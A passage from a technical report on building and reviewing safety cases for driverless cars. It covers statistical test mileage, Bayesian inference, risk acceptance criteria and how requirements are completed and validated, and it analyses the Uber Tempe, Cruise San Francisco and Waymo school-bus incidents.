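The safety case has to include arguments that the tests passed, that there were enough of them and that the testers carried them out in a trustworthy way. Someone who sees just the results can usually check only the first. A log of all tests is particularly useful for revealing repeated attempts. If a developer tests three versions of the software, each with a failure rate exactly at the allowed limit, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will pass the zero-failure test. A reviewer who sees only the successful test would think the chance was 5%.

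Hawkins and colleagues leave the developer to justify what is sufficient, rather than setting a number of tests or a confidence level. This is reasonable for guidance that covers everything from cars to medical devices. But two developers could both follow SACE and produce evidence of very different strength, so a reviewer still has to calculate how strong the evidence is.

### From 275 million miles to the fleets of 2026

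The best-known use of the zero-failure calculation is in a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show at 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. The figure became a standard part of the argument that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone.

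Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the RAND distance, but it does not establish the RAND claim, which also requires no deaths and an unchanged vehicle. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and it counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries.

The answer is clearer for types of crash that happen more often. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and have submitted the study to a journal. Waymo has to report even trivial contacts, whereas people often don't report minor crashes, so the researchers read the incident descriptions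 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of incidents across all the companies in the data.

The table below covers Waymo's 50 million miles. The expected numbers come from applying the study's human crash rates to the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
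|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Running into the vehicle in front (two vehicles) | 2 | 22 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 1.1 | 0 (no interval given) |

The first three rows support a claim that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, because each interval is entirely below 1. The pedestrian and cyclist rows are inconclusive. A fleet with the human rate would have about a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over this distance, so their absence is not surprising.

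Data from five times the distance can support more claims. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian up to June 2026, against 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 that injured a cyclist, against 65. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes of any kind and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The company chose the methods and supplied the mileage, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and publishes data that let others repeat the analysis. Earlier versions of the comparison, at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles, passed peer review. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes and the second found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

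The overall result is fairly convincing for city streets in the places Waymo served, because the company and an outside group agree on it. Teoh and colleagues warn that it may not apply to new locations or to other companies, which mostly don't publish their mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey adds the qualification "on a limited scale". Part of the reduction in injuries also comes from empty cars, since nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed. Aurora is much further from supporting such claims about its driverless trucks. Even if their first 250,000 miles had included no crashes, that would show only that they crash less than once every 83,000 miles or so.

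These figures would not show that the pedestrian requirement in this report is met, because they measure crashes per mile and the requirement limits contacts per encounter. To check it with field data, a fleet operator would have to record how often pedestrians entered the road at least 2.5 seconds ahead of a vehicle, including the many times when there was no contact.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

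The zero-failure test does not use anything the developer knew beforehand. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before testing, and updates it with the results. 95% confidence then means that the assessor considers it 95% probable that the vehicle meets the limit, whereas in the zero-failure test it means only that a vehicle that exceeds the limit would pass at most 5% of the time.

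A complete prior is hard to justify, and when failures are very rare the conclusion depends heavily on it. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to autonomous vehicles, requires the assessor to state only how confident they are that the vehicle has reached some engineering goal, and the lowest plausible failure rate, which is above zero because, for example, tyres sometimes burst. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

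In their main example, the goal is for the vehicle to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor starts out 90% confident that it is. The safety case only has to support the claim that the vehicle is as safe as human drivers, using the RAND figure for deaths. The most pessimistic assumption for the remaining 10% is that the vehicle is only just worse than a human driver, because testing is least likely to expose such a vehicle. The odds therefore start at 9 to 1 that the vehicle meets the goal. A vehicle that meets it has about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without causing a death, compared with about 47% for one just worse than a human driver. Driving that distance without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds to 19 to 1, which gives 95% confidence after a quarter of the RAND distance.

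The reduction in test miles comes entirely from the prior. Under the same formula, an assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million miles, and one who starts out 50% confident needs 273 million, almost the RAND figure. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no test miles, so a reviewer should examine the starting confidence at least as closely as the driving record.

Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for this confidence. One is verifying a safety subsystem simple enough to avoid machine learning, such as a monitor that stops the car. Others are simulation without failures and the record of similar systems, in particular what fraction of those that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. They advise caution about the validity of such historical data. Very few systems similar to driverless cars have long records, so 90% confidence in a hundredfold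 improvement would be hard to defend today.

The method is also much stricter than the ordinary calculation after one death. Supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles then takes 3.9 billion miles of driving, even with 90% starting confidence, instead of about 1.15 billion. Under the least favourable prior, the good vehicle would almost never cause a death, so a single death is strong evidence that the vehicle is not the good one.

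### After a software update

Suppose the developer retrains the pedestrian detector after 20,000 encounters without a contact. Strictly, the count towards 29,956 returns to zero even if the change was small, because the earlier encounters tested a different detector. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even small changes to a system's architecture or functions can alter its behaviour significantly, so earlier results may no longer represent it.

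Tests of the brakes still apply after the developer replaces the detector, and so does a proof about the planner, as long as the new detector reports pedestrians in the form the proof assumed. Engineers can rerun the perception tests and simulations fairly cheaply. The miles driven by the whole vehicle are the main difficulty, because they were driven with a slightly different vehicle and are too expensive to repeat.

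Zhao and colleagues calculate how far a new version must drive, given the old version's record. Suppose the old version drove 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80% confidence it needs about 170 million. The last figure is larger than the original 69 million because the calculation for the old version started from 90% confidence that it had reached the engineering goal, whereas the assessor's only prior belief about the new version is that it is probably no worse than the old one. The same calculation applies when a company moves the same car to a new city.

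*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) observes that existing practice often either keeps or discards all the old evidence, and proposes weighting it instead. The developer must still explain why the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. For an update, the developer can use the stated requirements to compare the two versions.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover many software releases. The company defends combining them on the grounds that smaller groups would give less certain results and that researchers do the same with features such as automatic emergency braking. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but the combined results are weaker evidence about a newly installed release, for which Waymo relies on its release criteria. Waymo argues that good results on the road also build confidence in the process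 that approved each release. Outsiders could test this argument better if Waymo published its predicted crash rates before each release, because they could then compare the predictions with the results.

A developer can also limit the harm a bad update could do while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that links each stage of a deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will operate without failure over a limited future period. A developer might first install the update on 20 cars and claim only that they will probably complete the next 10,000 miles safely, which requires far less evidence than a claim about the whole fleet for a year.

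## Showing that meeting the requirements would be safe enough

Suppose the developer finishes all the planned tests and shows that the car meets the pedestrian requirement. A regulator could accept the evidence and still have good reason to keep the car off the road, because the requirement doesn't cover pedestrians who enter the road less than 2.5 seconds ahead of the car.

### 97 contacts inside the requirement, 300 outside it

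As an illustration, suppose the pedestrian gives at least 2.5 seconds of warning in 97% of a million encounters. The requirement covers these 970,000 encounters and allows contact in at most 1 in 10,000 of them, or 97 in total. It sets no limit for the other 30,000. If the car hits someone in 1 of every 100 of those, it hits 300 more people.

The total is 397, or about 1 in 2,500 encounters. This is four times the rate in the requirement, yet the car meets the requirement. Making the car ten times better in the encounters the requirement covers would reduce the total only to about 310, while halving the contacts in the other encounters would reduce it to 247.

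Slowing down beside parked vans would prevent some of the 300. If someone steps out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, the car is still doing about 24 km/h when it reaches her, assuming the same half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s² as before. A car doing 30 km/h stops 2 metres short of her.

The developer would get no credit under the requirement for making the car slow down, and might even find the requirement harder to meet. If a pedestrian enters the road 25 metres ahead, a car travelling at 40 km/h has 2.25 seconds of warning, which is too little for the encounter to count, while a car at 30 km/h has 3 seconds, which is enough. A car that never slows down could therefore hit more people and still get a better score.

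### Complete and valid

Bloomfield and colleagues' side claim holds only if the set of requirements is complete (it covers every known hazardous scenario) and valid (meeting them brings the risk to an acceptable level).

The developer could make the example complete, at least for pedestrians, by adding a requirement that the car hits at most 1 in 100 of those who give less than 2.5 seconds of warning. A limit would then apply to every encounter, but the car could still hit 397 people. Whether that is acceptable is a question of validity, which the developer can't answer with any list of scenarios.

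Bloomfield and colleagues call completeness a "difficult property to claim with absolute assurance except in trivial cases". They also want the developer to check the requirements against safety law, standards and other principles that affect safety, such as fairness. This may turn up requirements that a study of the vehicle would miss. But they warn that few standards exist for autonomous systems and most are unproven, so a developer could comply with all of them and still have gaps.

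### Looking for hazardous scenarios

The evidence for completeness starts with hazard analysis, which should identify the hazardous scenarios, their credible causes and the possible measures against them. Bloomfield and colleagues list STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) as one method, which can find hazards even when no component fails. Engineers draw the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for possible causes. For example, the planner may omit a braking command because it wrongly places a pedestrian on the pavement.

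The table applies these questions to the command to brake.

| Problem with the command | Hazardous scenario | Requirement that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A pedestrian crosses ahead and the car keeps going | The pedestrian requirement, if she gives 2.5 seconds of warning |
| Unnecessary | The car brakes hard for nothing, with a lorry close behind | A limit on false alarms |
| Too late | Someone steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead | None |
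| Ends too soon | The car stops for a small child, loses sight of her below the bonnet and moves off | None |

The right-hand column also makes the table a small traceability matrix, which shows two gaps. However, STPA covers only what is in the engineers' diagram. If they leave out the doors, they won't find the scenario in which a passenger opens one into the path of a cyclist. ISO 21448 illustrates STPA in an annex, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies STPA to an autonomous vehicle to examine how well it suits the standard's purposes.

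SACE, the York guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, has a related method that starts from the system's decisions. Engineers break each operating scenario into steps and find the points where the system has to choose. At each point, they list the combinations of the true state of the world, what the system believes and the options open to it. For a robot with a possible object in its path, there are 16 combinations, because the object is there or not, the robot believes it is there or not, and the robot can continue, slow down, change path or stop. Some combinations are impossible, since a robot cannot steer around an object it has not detected. Others are easy to overlook. For example, a car that wrongly believes there is a cyclist on a roundabout may stop without warning, and the car behind may run into it.

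The finished description of a hazardous scenario leaves out what the system believed. In one SACE example, a car approaches a roundabout with a cyclist on it to the right, and enters. The car may have missed the cyclist or misjudged her speed, but Hawkins and colleagues treat such beliefs as possible causes of the scenario, not as part of it. A requirement that addresses the scenario should protect the cyclist in either case.

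Hawkins and colleagues advise the makers of a shuttle for pedestrian areas to list children and adults separately, because a system that is safe around adults may not be safe around children. But every extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse, so the developer has to decide how much detail to include and justify that choice.

### Checking each scenario against the requirements

A traceability matrix shows only that somebody linked a requirement to a hazard. An engineer could write "car hits a pedestrian" in one column and the pedestrian requirement in the next, and the matrix would not show the 300 contacts.

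SACE is stricter, requiring the developer to justify, for each hazardous scenario, the claim that the risk is sufficiently low if the system meets its safe operating concept, which contains the requirements. The reviewer can therefore assume that the system works as specified and check only whether the risk would then be low enough. Suppose that in one scenario a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and the car continues at 40 km/h. The car could do this every time without breaking the pedestrian requirement, so the claim is false for that scenario.

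The check also depends on assumptions about people. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of assuming that pedestrians always use crossings. The software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 contained a similar assumption. They recommend recording and reviewing such assumptions. The 3% figure is one of them. If people learn that driverless cars reliably stop and begin to step out later, the share might rise to 5%. The requirement would then allow 95 contacts in the encounters it covers, and the rest would produce 500, so the total would rise by half without any change to the car.

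### Scenarios that nobody has listed

Nobody can trace a requirement to a hazard that is missing from the list. ISO 26262 does not help here, because it deals with malfunctions and "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", as ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to its companion standard, ISO 21448. The causes of hazards that ISO 21448 covers include "insufficiencies of specification", which include inadequate requirements.

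ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, then reduce the risk from the known ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the areas represent numbers of scenarios, not amounts of risk. A developer could discover 500 new scenarios that almost never happen and hardly reduce the risk, while the parked van alone could account for most of it.

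The developer has to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly, and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. Nobody can write a test for a scenario they have not thought of, but a random sample of ordinary traffic will include such scenarios about as often as they happen. Suppose the developer has never considered short warnings, and replays 10,000 randomly recorded encounters in a good simulator. The simulated car would hit about four people on average, but the developer would expect at most one. The developer has to count every contact, including those outside the requirement, to discover the difference.

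ISO 21448 leaves much of the risk measurement to the developer. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) finds that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but has no metric for the number or likelihood of hazardous scenarios. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), the standard also uses "hazardous behaviour" frequently without defining it. Two teams could therefore count different events and reach different risk figures.

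### What the rate of surprises reveals

A hypothetical suburb and old port illustrate what engineers can learn from surprises about the scenarios still missing from their list. In each place, a car meets something its engineers did not plan for once every 1,000 km. The suburb has ten kinds of such event, each occurring once every 10,000 km. The port has 10,000 kinds, each occurring once every 10 million km.

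After 100,000 km, the engineers in each place have logged about 100 events. In the suburb, they have seen each of the ten kinds about ten times, and fixing all ten kinds would stop the surprises. In the port, they have seen almost 100 different kinds, nearly all of them once, and fixing every one would remove only about 1% of future surprises.

The Good–Turing estimator measures this difference by estimating the probability that the next event will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. The estimate is close to 0 in the suburb and close to 99% in the port.

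The estimate is much less useful for showing that surprises are very rare. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery using AI, gives the standard error bounds as roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of events. With 100 events this is about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish the suburb from the port. Reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take about a million events. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) also notes that no estimator works for every possible distribution. The method assumes that future events come from the same distribution as past ones, so a low estimate in the suburb is not evidence that surprises are rare in the port.

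Someone also has to decide whether a fox and a dog in the road are one kind of event or two. The estimate gives a harmless new kind of event the same weight as a deadly one, so the developer has to judge severity separately.

Because some surprises will remain, the developer should also write requirements that cover scenarios without naming them. For example, if the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see to be clear, it should stop for a sofa in the road even if no engineer anticipated one. Hawkins and colleagues similarly say that unanticipated scenarios are part of the reason autonomous systems need resilience. ISO 21448 requires field monitoring after release, which can include checking whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate. If the developer predicted 97 contacts in a million encounters and the fleet has 40 in the first 100,000, either the requirements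 are incomplete or the car does not meet them.

### How much risk to accept

Validity depends on the acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 lists several principles for setting one, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same car. Suppose that in the same million encounters, human drivers would hit 500 people and an established driverless service would hit 350. Suppose also that slowing down beside parked vans would prevent 200 of the car's 397 contacts but add a minute to a typical trip.

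| Principle | Test | Result for a car that hits 397 people |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | No further measure is worth its cost | Fails, if a minute per trip is a reasonable price for preventing 200 contacts |
| At least as good as today (known by its French initials, GAMAB) | No more risk than a comparable system already in use | Fails: 397 against 350 |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human driving | Passes: 397 against 500 |
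| Several criteria at once | Less harm overall, no vulnerable group worse off, and more | Fails if it hits 90 children and human drivers would hit 60 |

ALARP has the advantage that a developer can't stop improving the car as soon as it is safer than human drivers. But it sets no maximum risk, so a very dangerous system could satisfy it if there were no affordable remedy. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore require the risk to be tolerable as well. Checking an ALARP claim requires a list of the measures the developer considered and the reasons for rejecting some of them.

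A requirement to be "at least as good as today" is easier to check if the existing system has good records, and it becomes stricter as systems improve. But the first system of its kind has no comparable system to match, and a poor existing system sets a low standard.

Positive risk balance is the most intuitive of these principles for driverless cars, and an ISO 21448 example about unnecessary braking by an automatic emergency braking system shows how to express it as a number. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* interprets the example as a positive risk balance: the system must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers run into the vehicle in front. If the drivers in a country cover 600 billion km a year and have 200,000 such collisions, the limit is one unnecessary braking every 3 million km. To show that the system meets this limit using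 the zero-failure calculation, the developer needs about 9 million km of driving without any unnecessary braking.

This limit is strict in one respect, because most unnecessary braking does not cause a crash. But the system cannot prevent all rear-end collisions, so it might meet the limit and still cause more than it prevents. The example allows for a safety factor, which somebody has to choose.

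The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters even more. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous types of road as on the safest. A company that drives only on the safest roads could have twice the death rate of human drivers there and still be below the state average.

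There is also no agreement on how much safer the car should be. Koopman and Widen cite a RAND report that popularised the idea of deploying driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. They also cite a study by Liu, Yang and Xu in which cars four to five times as safe might be tolerable, but broad acceptance would take about a hundredfold improvement.

### Why one total may not be enough

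Koopman and Widen accept positive risk balance as necessary but argue that it is insufficient. They want a driverless car to meet six criteria simultaneously:

- It does less harm than human drivers on comparable roads in vehicles with comparable safety equipment.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
- It almost never drives in a way that would count as negligent in a person, and it drives defensively.
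- Its developer follows the industry's own safety standards.
- Each of its behaviours, taken separately, is free of unreasonable risk or has a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable.
- Its developer has dealt with ethical questions, such as who is accountable for a crash.

In one of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases, a fleet halves road deaths, but everyone it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, cars reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. Both fleets have a positive risk balance, but Koopman and Widen think the public might still reject them. They note that a person who has saved many lives is not excused for killing someone by running a red light.

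Comparing the computer driver with human drivers in cars with the same safety equipment prevents a subtler problem, called a risk subsidy. Suppose an average fleet has 100 deaths over some distance. Over the same distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking would have 80 deaths with human drivers and 90 with the computer driving. The company can truthfully claim 10% fewer deaths than the average fleet, but its computer driver causes ten more deaths than people would in the same cars.

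These cases are a convincing argument against relying on a single total, but they don't settle how much a society should give up to avoid shifting risk. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting the vehicle would protect pedestrians who gain nothing from the technology, but 900 more people would die overall. Someone who counts every life equally could reasonably accept it.

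The criteria are also hard to test as they stand. "Vanishingly small" negligence needs a numerical threshold. Checking for harm to particular groups takes a lot of data, and testing enough groups will produce false alarms. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 groups, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will on average flag one of them as worse off. A developer who adopts these criteria should therefore name the groups in advance and state how large an increase in risk would count as a failure.

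### Does the argument ever end?

A sceptic could object that nobody can ever establish that requirements are adequate. Requirements are adequate if they keep the risk within the acceptance criterion, but someone must then show that the criterion is adequate, which takes another criterion, and so on. The regress ends only when someone declares a level of risk acceptable, so on this view an argument for adequacy rests on opinion, even if it includes calculations.

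The argument does end in a value judgement, as the sceptic says, but most of what can go wrong comes before that point. Whether 3% or 5% of pedestrians give a short warning is a question of fact, and so is how often the car hits them. Someone who would accept 500 contacts in a million encounters and someone who would accept only 100 can agree that this car will cause about 397, and that a safety case would be misleading if it mentioned only the 97. Once the criterion is in writing, whether the car meets it is also a question of fact, and a developer who relaxes it after a bad result has to do so openly.

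Engineers make value judgements throughout the safety argument, including when they decide which causes are "credible", which measures are "practicable", which human drivers to compare with and which groups to examine. A developer who states only the final criterion therefore hides some of these judgements. The safety case should state each one, with the reason for it and the name of whoever made it.

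### Who could decide what is safe enough

Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists and treat it as an input to SACE, because it depends on legal and ethical questions outside their method. A developer could therefore carry out every SACE activity well and still reach a conclusion that nobody outside the company would accept.

Asking the public does not necessarily produce a definition either. Hawkins and colleagues describe a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average human driver. None received a majority. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Validation of safety requirements*, stakeholders may disagree about what is sufficiently safe, and it is often important to involve a range of them.

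The developer knows most about the risks, but also profits from taking them. An assessor may have the expertise to judge the evidence, but has no authority to accept risk for strangers. Passengers can accept some risk for themselves, but not for pedestrians. A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, can most legitimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because it can weigh the interests of everyone on the road and has to answer to them. Koopman and Widen report that the German government's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view in 2017, when it made regulators responsible for ensuring safety.

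If no public body has set a criterion, the developer has to propose one, preferably after consulting the people who would bear the risk. The safety case should label the criterion as the developer's proposal and give the expected number of contacts separately. A regulator who thinks 397 contacts is too many can then reject the criterion without redoing the engineering.

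## Accidents traced to missing or inadequate requirements

Someone has to notice when a requirement is missing, no matter who sets the acceptance criterion. With automated vehicles, people have sometimes noticed only after a car hurt someone or a school bus camera filmed a violation. In each of the three cases below, the developer may have omitted a requirement, written an inadequate one, or written an adequate one that the vehicle did not meet.

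As at Warsaw, the answer depends partly on how the requirement is worded. All three developers presumably wanted their cars not to endanger people, and if that is the requirement, every case is a failure to meet it. It is more useful to examine the specific requirements the engineers built to.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg at about 10 p.m. as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB determines the causes of accidents but cannot order anyone to fix them.

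According to Smart Cities Dive, NTSB investigators found that Uber had not designed the system to deal with pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. The timings below come from the NTSB's findings, some of them as retold by Bus & Motorcoach News and the newsletter article *Blind Spot*.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed its classification of her several times, never settling on "pedestrian" |
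| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her, as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, then waited one second |
| 0.2 | Began to slow gently and sounded an alarm |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. The sensors had detected her well before the car had to start braking. At 40 mph (64 km/h), with a half-second reaction and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 36 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2 seconds at that speed.

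Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second wait because they were worried about false alarms and wanted the system to check the danger, or the operator to take over, before the car braked hard. They also designed the car not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid the collision. Braking at 6 m/s² when the collision was 1.2 seconds away would have reduced the impact speed from nearly 40 mph to about 18 mph. Uber seems to have had no requirement to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

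This is the clearest of the three cases. The system had no requirement to predict the paths of pedestrians away from crosswalks, and its design relied on a false domain assumption about where people cross. A reviewer with a list of requirements that mentioned only pedestrians at crosswalks could have found the gap by asking about pedestrians elsewhere. But such a list may not have existed, since Fortune (2019) reports that the Uber unit testing the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

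If Uber's safety argument relied on the operator to deal with whatever the unfinished test vehicle could not, it needed requirements that kept her attentive. Instead, less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each test car to one. The operator was looking at her phone, and NTSB's *Highway Accident Report* gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

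Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. At 40 mph, the car would then have been over 70 metres away, about twice the distance it needed to stop. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the fault that killed her, but it is a single test, and the engineers already knew what the software should do in it.

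### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when a human-driven car hit a woman crossing against the light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

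Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in its recall report that the cause was software that had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was designed to leave the traffic lane after one. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the woman's lower legs were visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software was not tracking her. Exponent also thought an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

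A car that stays in its lane after every scrape may cause another crash or block a fire engine, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars getting in the way, so it was sensible to have the car pull over after some collisions. Cruise did not publish the requirement, so outsiders cannot be sure whether it was inadequate or the car failed to meet it. If the car was required to stay still after running someone over and to pull over only after a minor side impact, the requirement was adequate and the car did not meet it. The requirement was inadequate if it only said to pull over after anything the car classified as a side impact, because a cyclist hit from the side can also end up under a car. Cruise's recall report attributes the failure to the collision detection software, which favours the first reading.

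On either reading, a reviewer had a fair chance of spotting the danger beforehand. Hazard analysis includes asking when a command would be dangerous, and moving off after a collision is obviously dangerous when somebody is under the car. A reviewer could have recognized this without imagining that a second car would throw the person there.

Road testing was much less likely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have a 37% chance of driving 10 million miles without such a crash.

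Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that the cars would stay still in such cases. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Anyone who relied on them would have seen only a collision that a human driver had started, and would have had no reason to examine the requirement to pull over.

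### Stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a folding stop sign on the side) extended. Waymo had designed its cars to do this, and also to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles.

The aims of waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way came into conflict after a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users were about to do. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA, Waymo explains that the software could now determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and make the car drive on to let the bus through. The earliest case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus with its stop arm still out.

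On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. News coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that stops its cars from giving more weight to getting out of the way than to staying still for the bus. It recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

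The wording of the fix suggests that Waymo had both requirements but had not ranked them properly, which would make the set inadequate. However, the features for letting buses through were older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before, so Waymo may have ranked the requirements correctly and the new prediction method may have broken something that used to work. The recall report is compatible with either explanation. A reviewer comparing the two requirements could have asked what the car does when it thinks it is blocking a school bus that is letting children off. The question would have been useful even before August, when the car would probably still have passed its tests.

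Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the school district on 5 November that software updates were in place, though some of those may have involved cars that did not have the fix yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused.

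One of the violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

If the requirement was that the car wait unless a remote worker confirmed the signals were off, the car met it, but the requirement was inadequate because it relied on the domain assumption that remote workers answer correctly. If the requirement applied to the whole service, including its staff, the service did not meet it. Ranking the two driving requirements correctly would have made no difference.

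When NHTSA began its investigation, it did not have Waymo's rule for when a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, first asks Waymo for the criteria that the car or a remote worker uses to decide this. Anyone who had read those criteria before the launch could have asked what happens when the remote worker is wrong.

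By late January, Austin's count had reached about 24, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. That is around five more in nine weeks, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week in the autumn. The fix probably helped, but the numbers are small, the nine weeks included the winter holidays, and the amount of driving may have changed.

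On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. This shows that the problem persisted, but it doesn't show how well the fix worked, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months beforehand. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires somebody to record the violation, and most American schools close for the summer.

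The investigation was still open on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026 and has not yet given a probable cause. Some proposed laws now explicitly mention school buses.

Waymo argues that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Human drivers in Austin had been illegally passing stopped school buses more than 10,000 times a year, and five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. A fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus, which NHTSA has asked Waymo for. "No worse than local drivers" would also be a very weak requirement. Waymo's Safety Board considered the human rates and still decided on a recall.

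### A child behind a parked car

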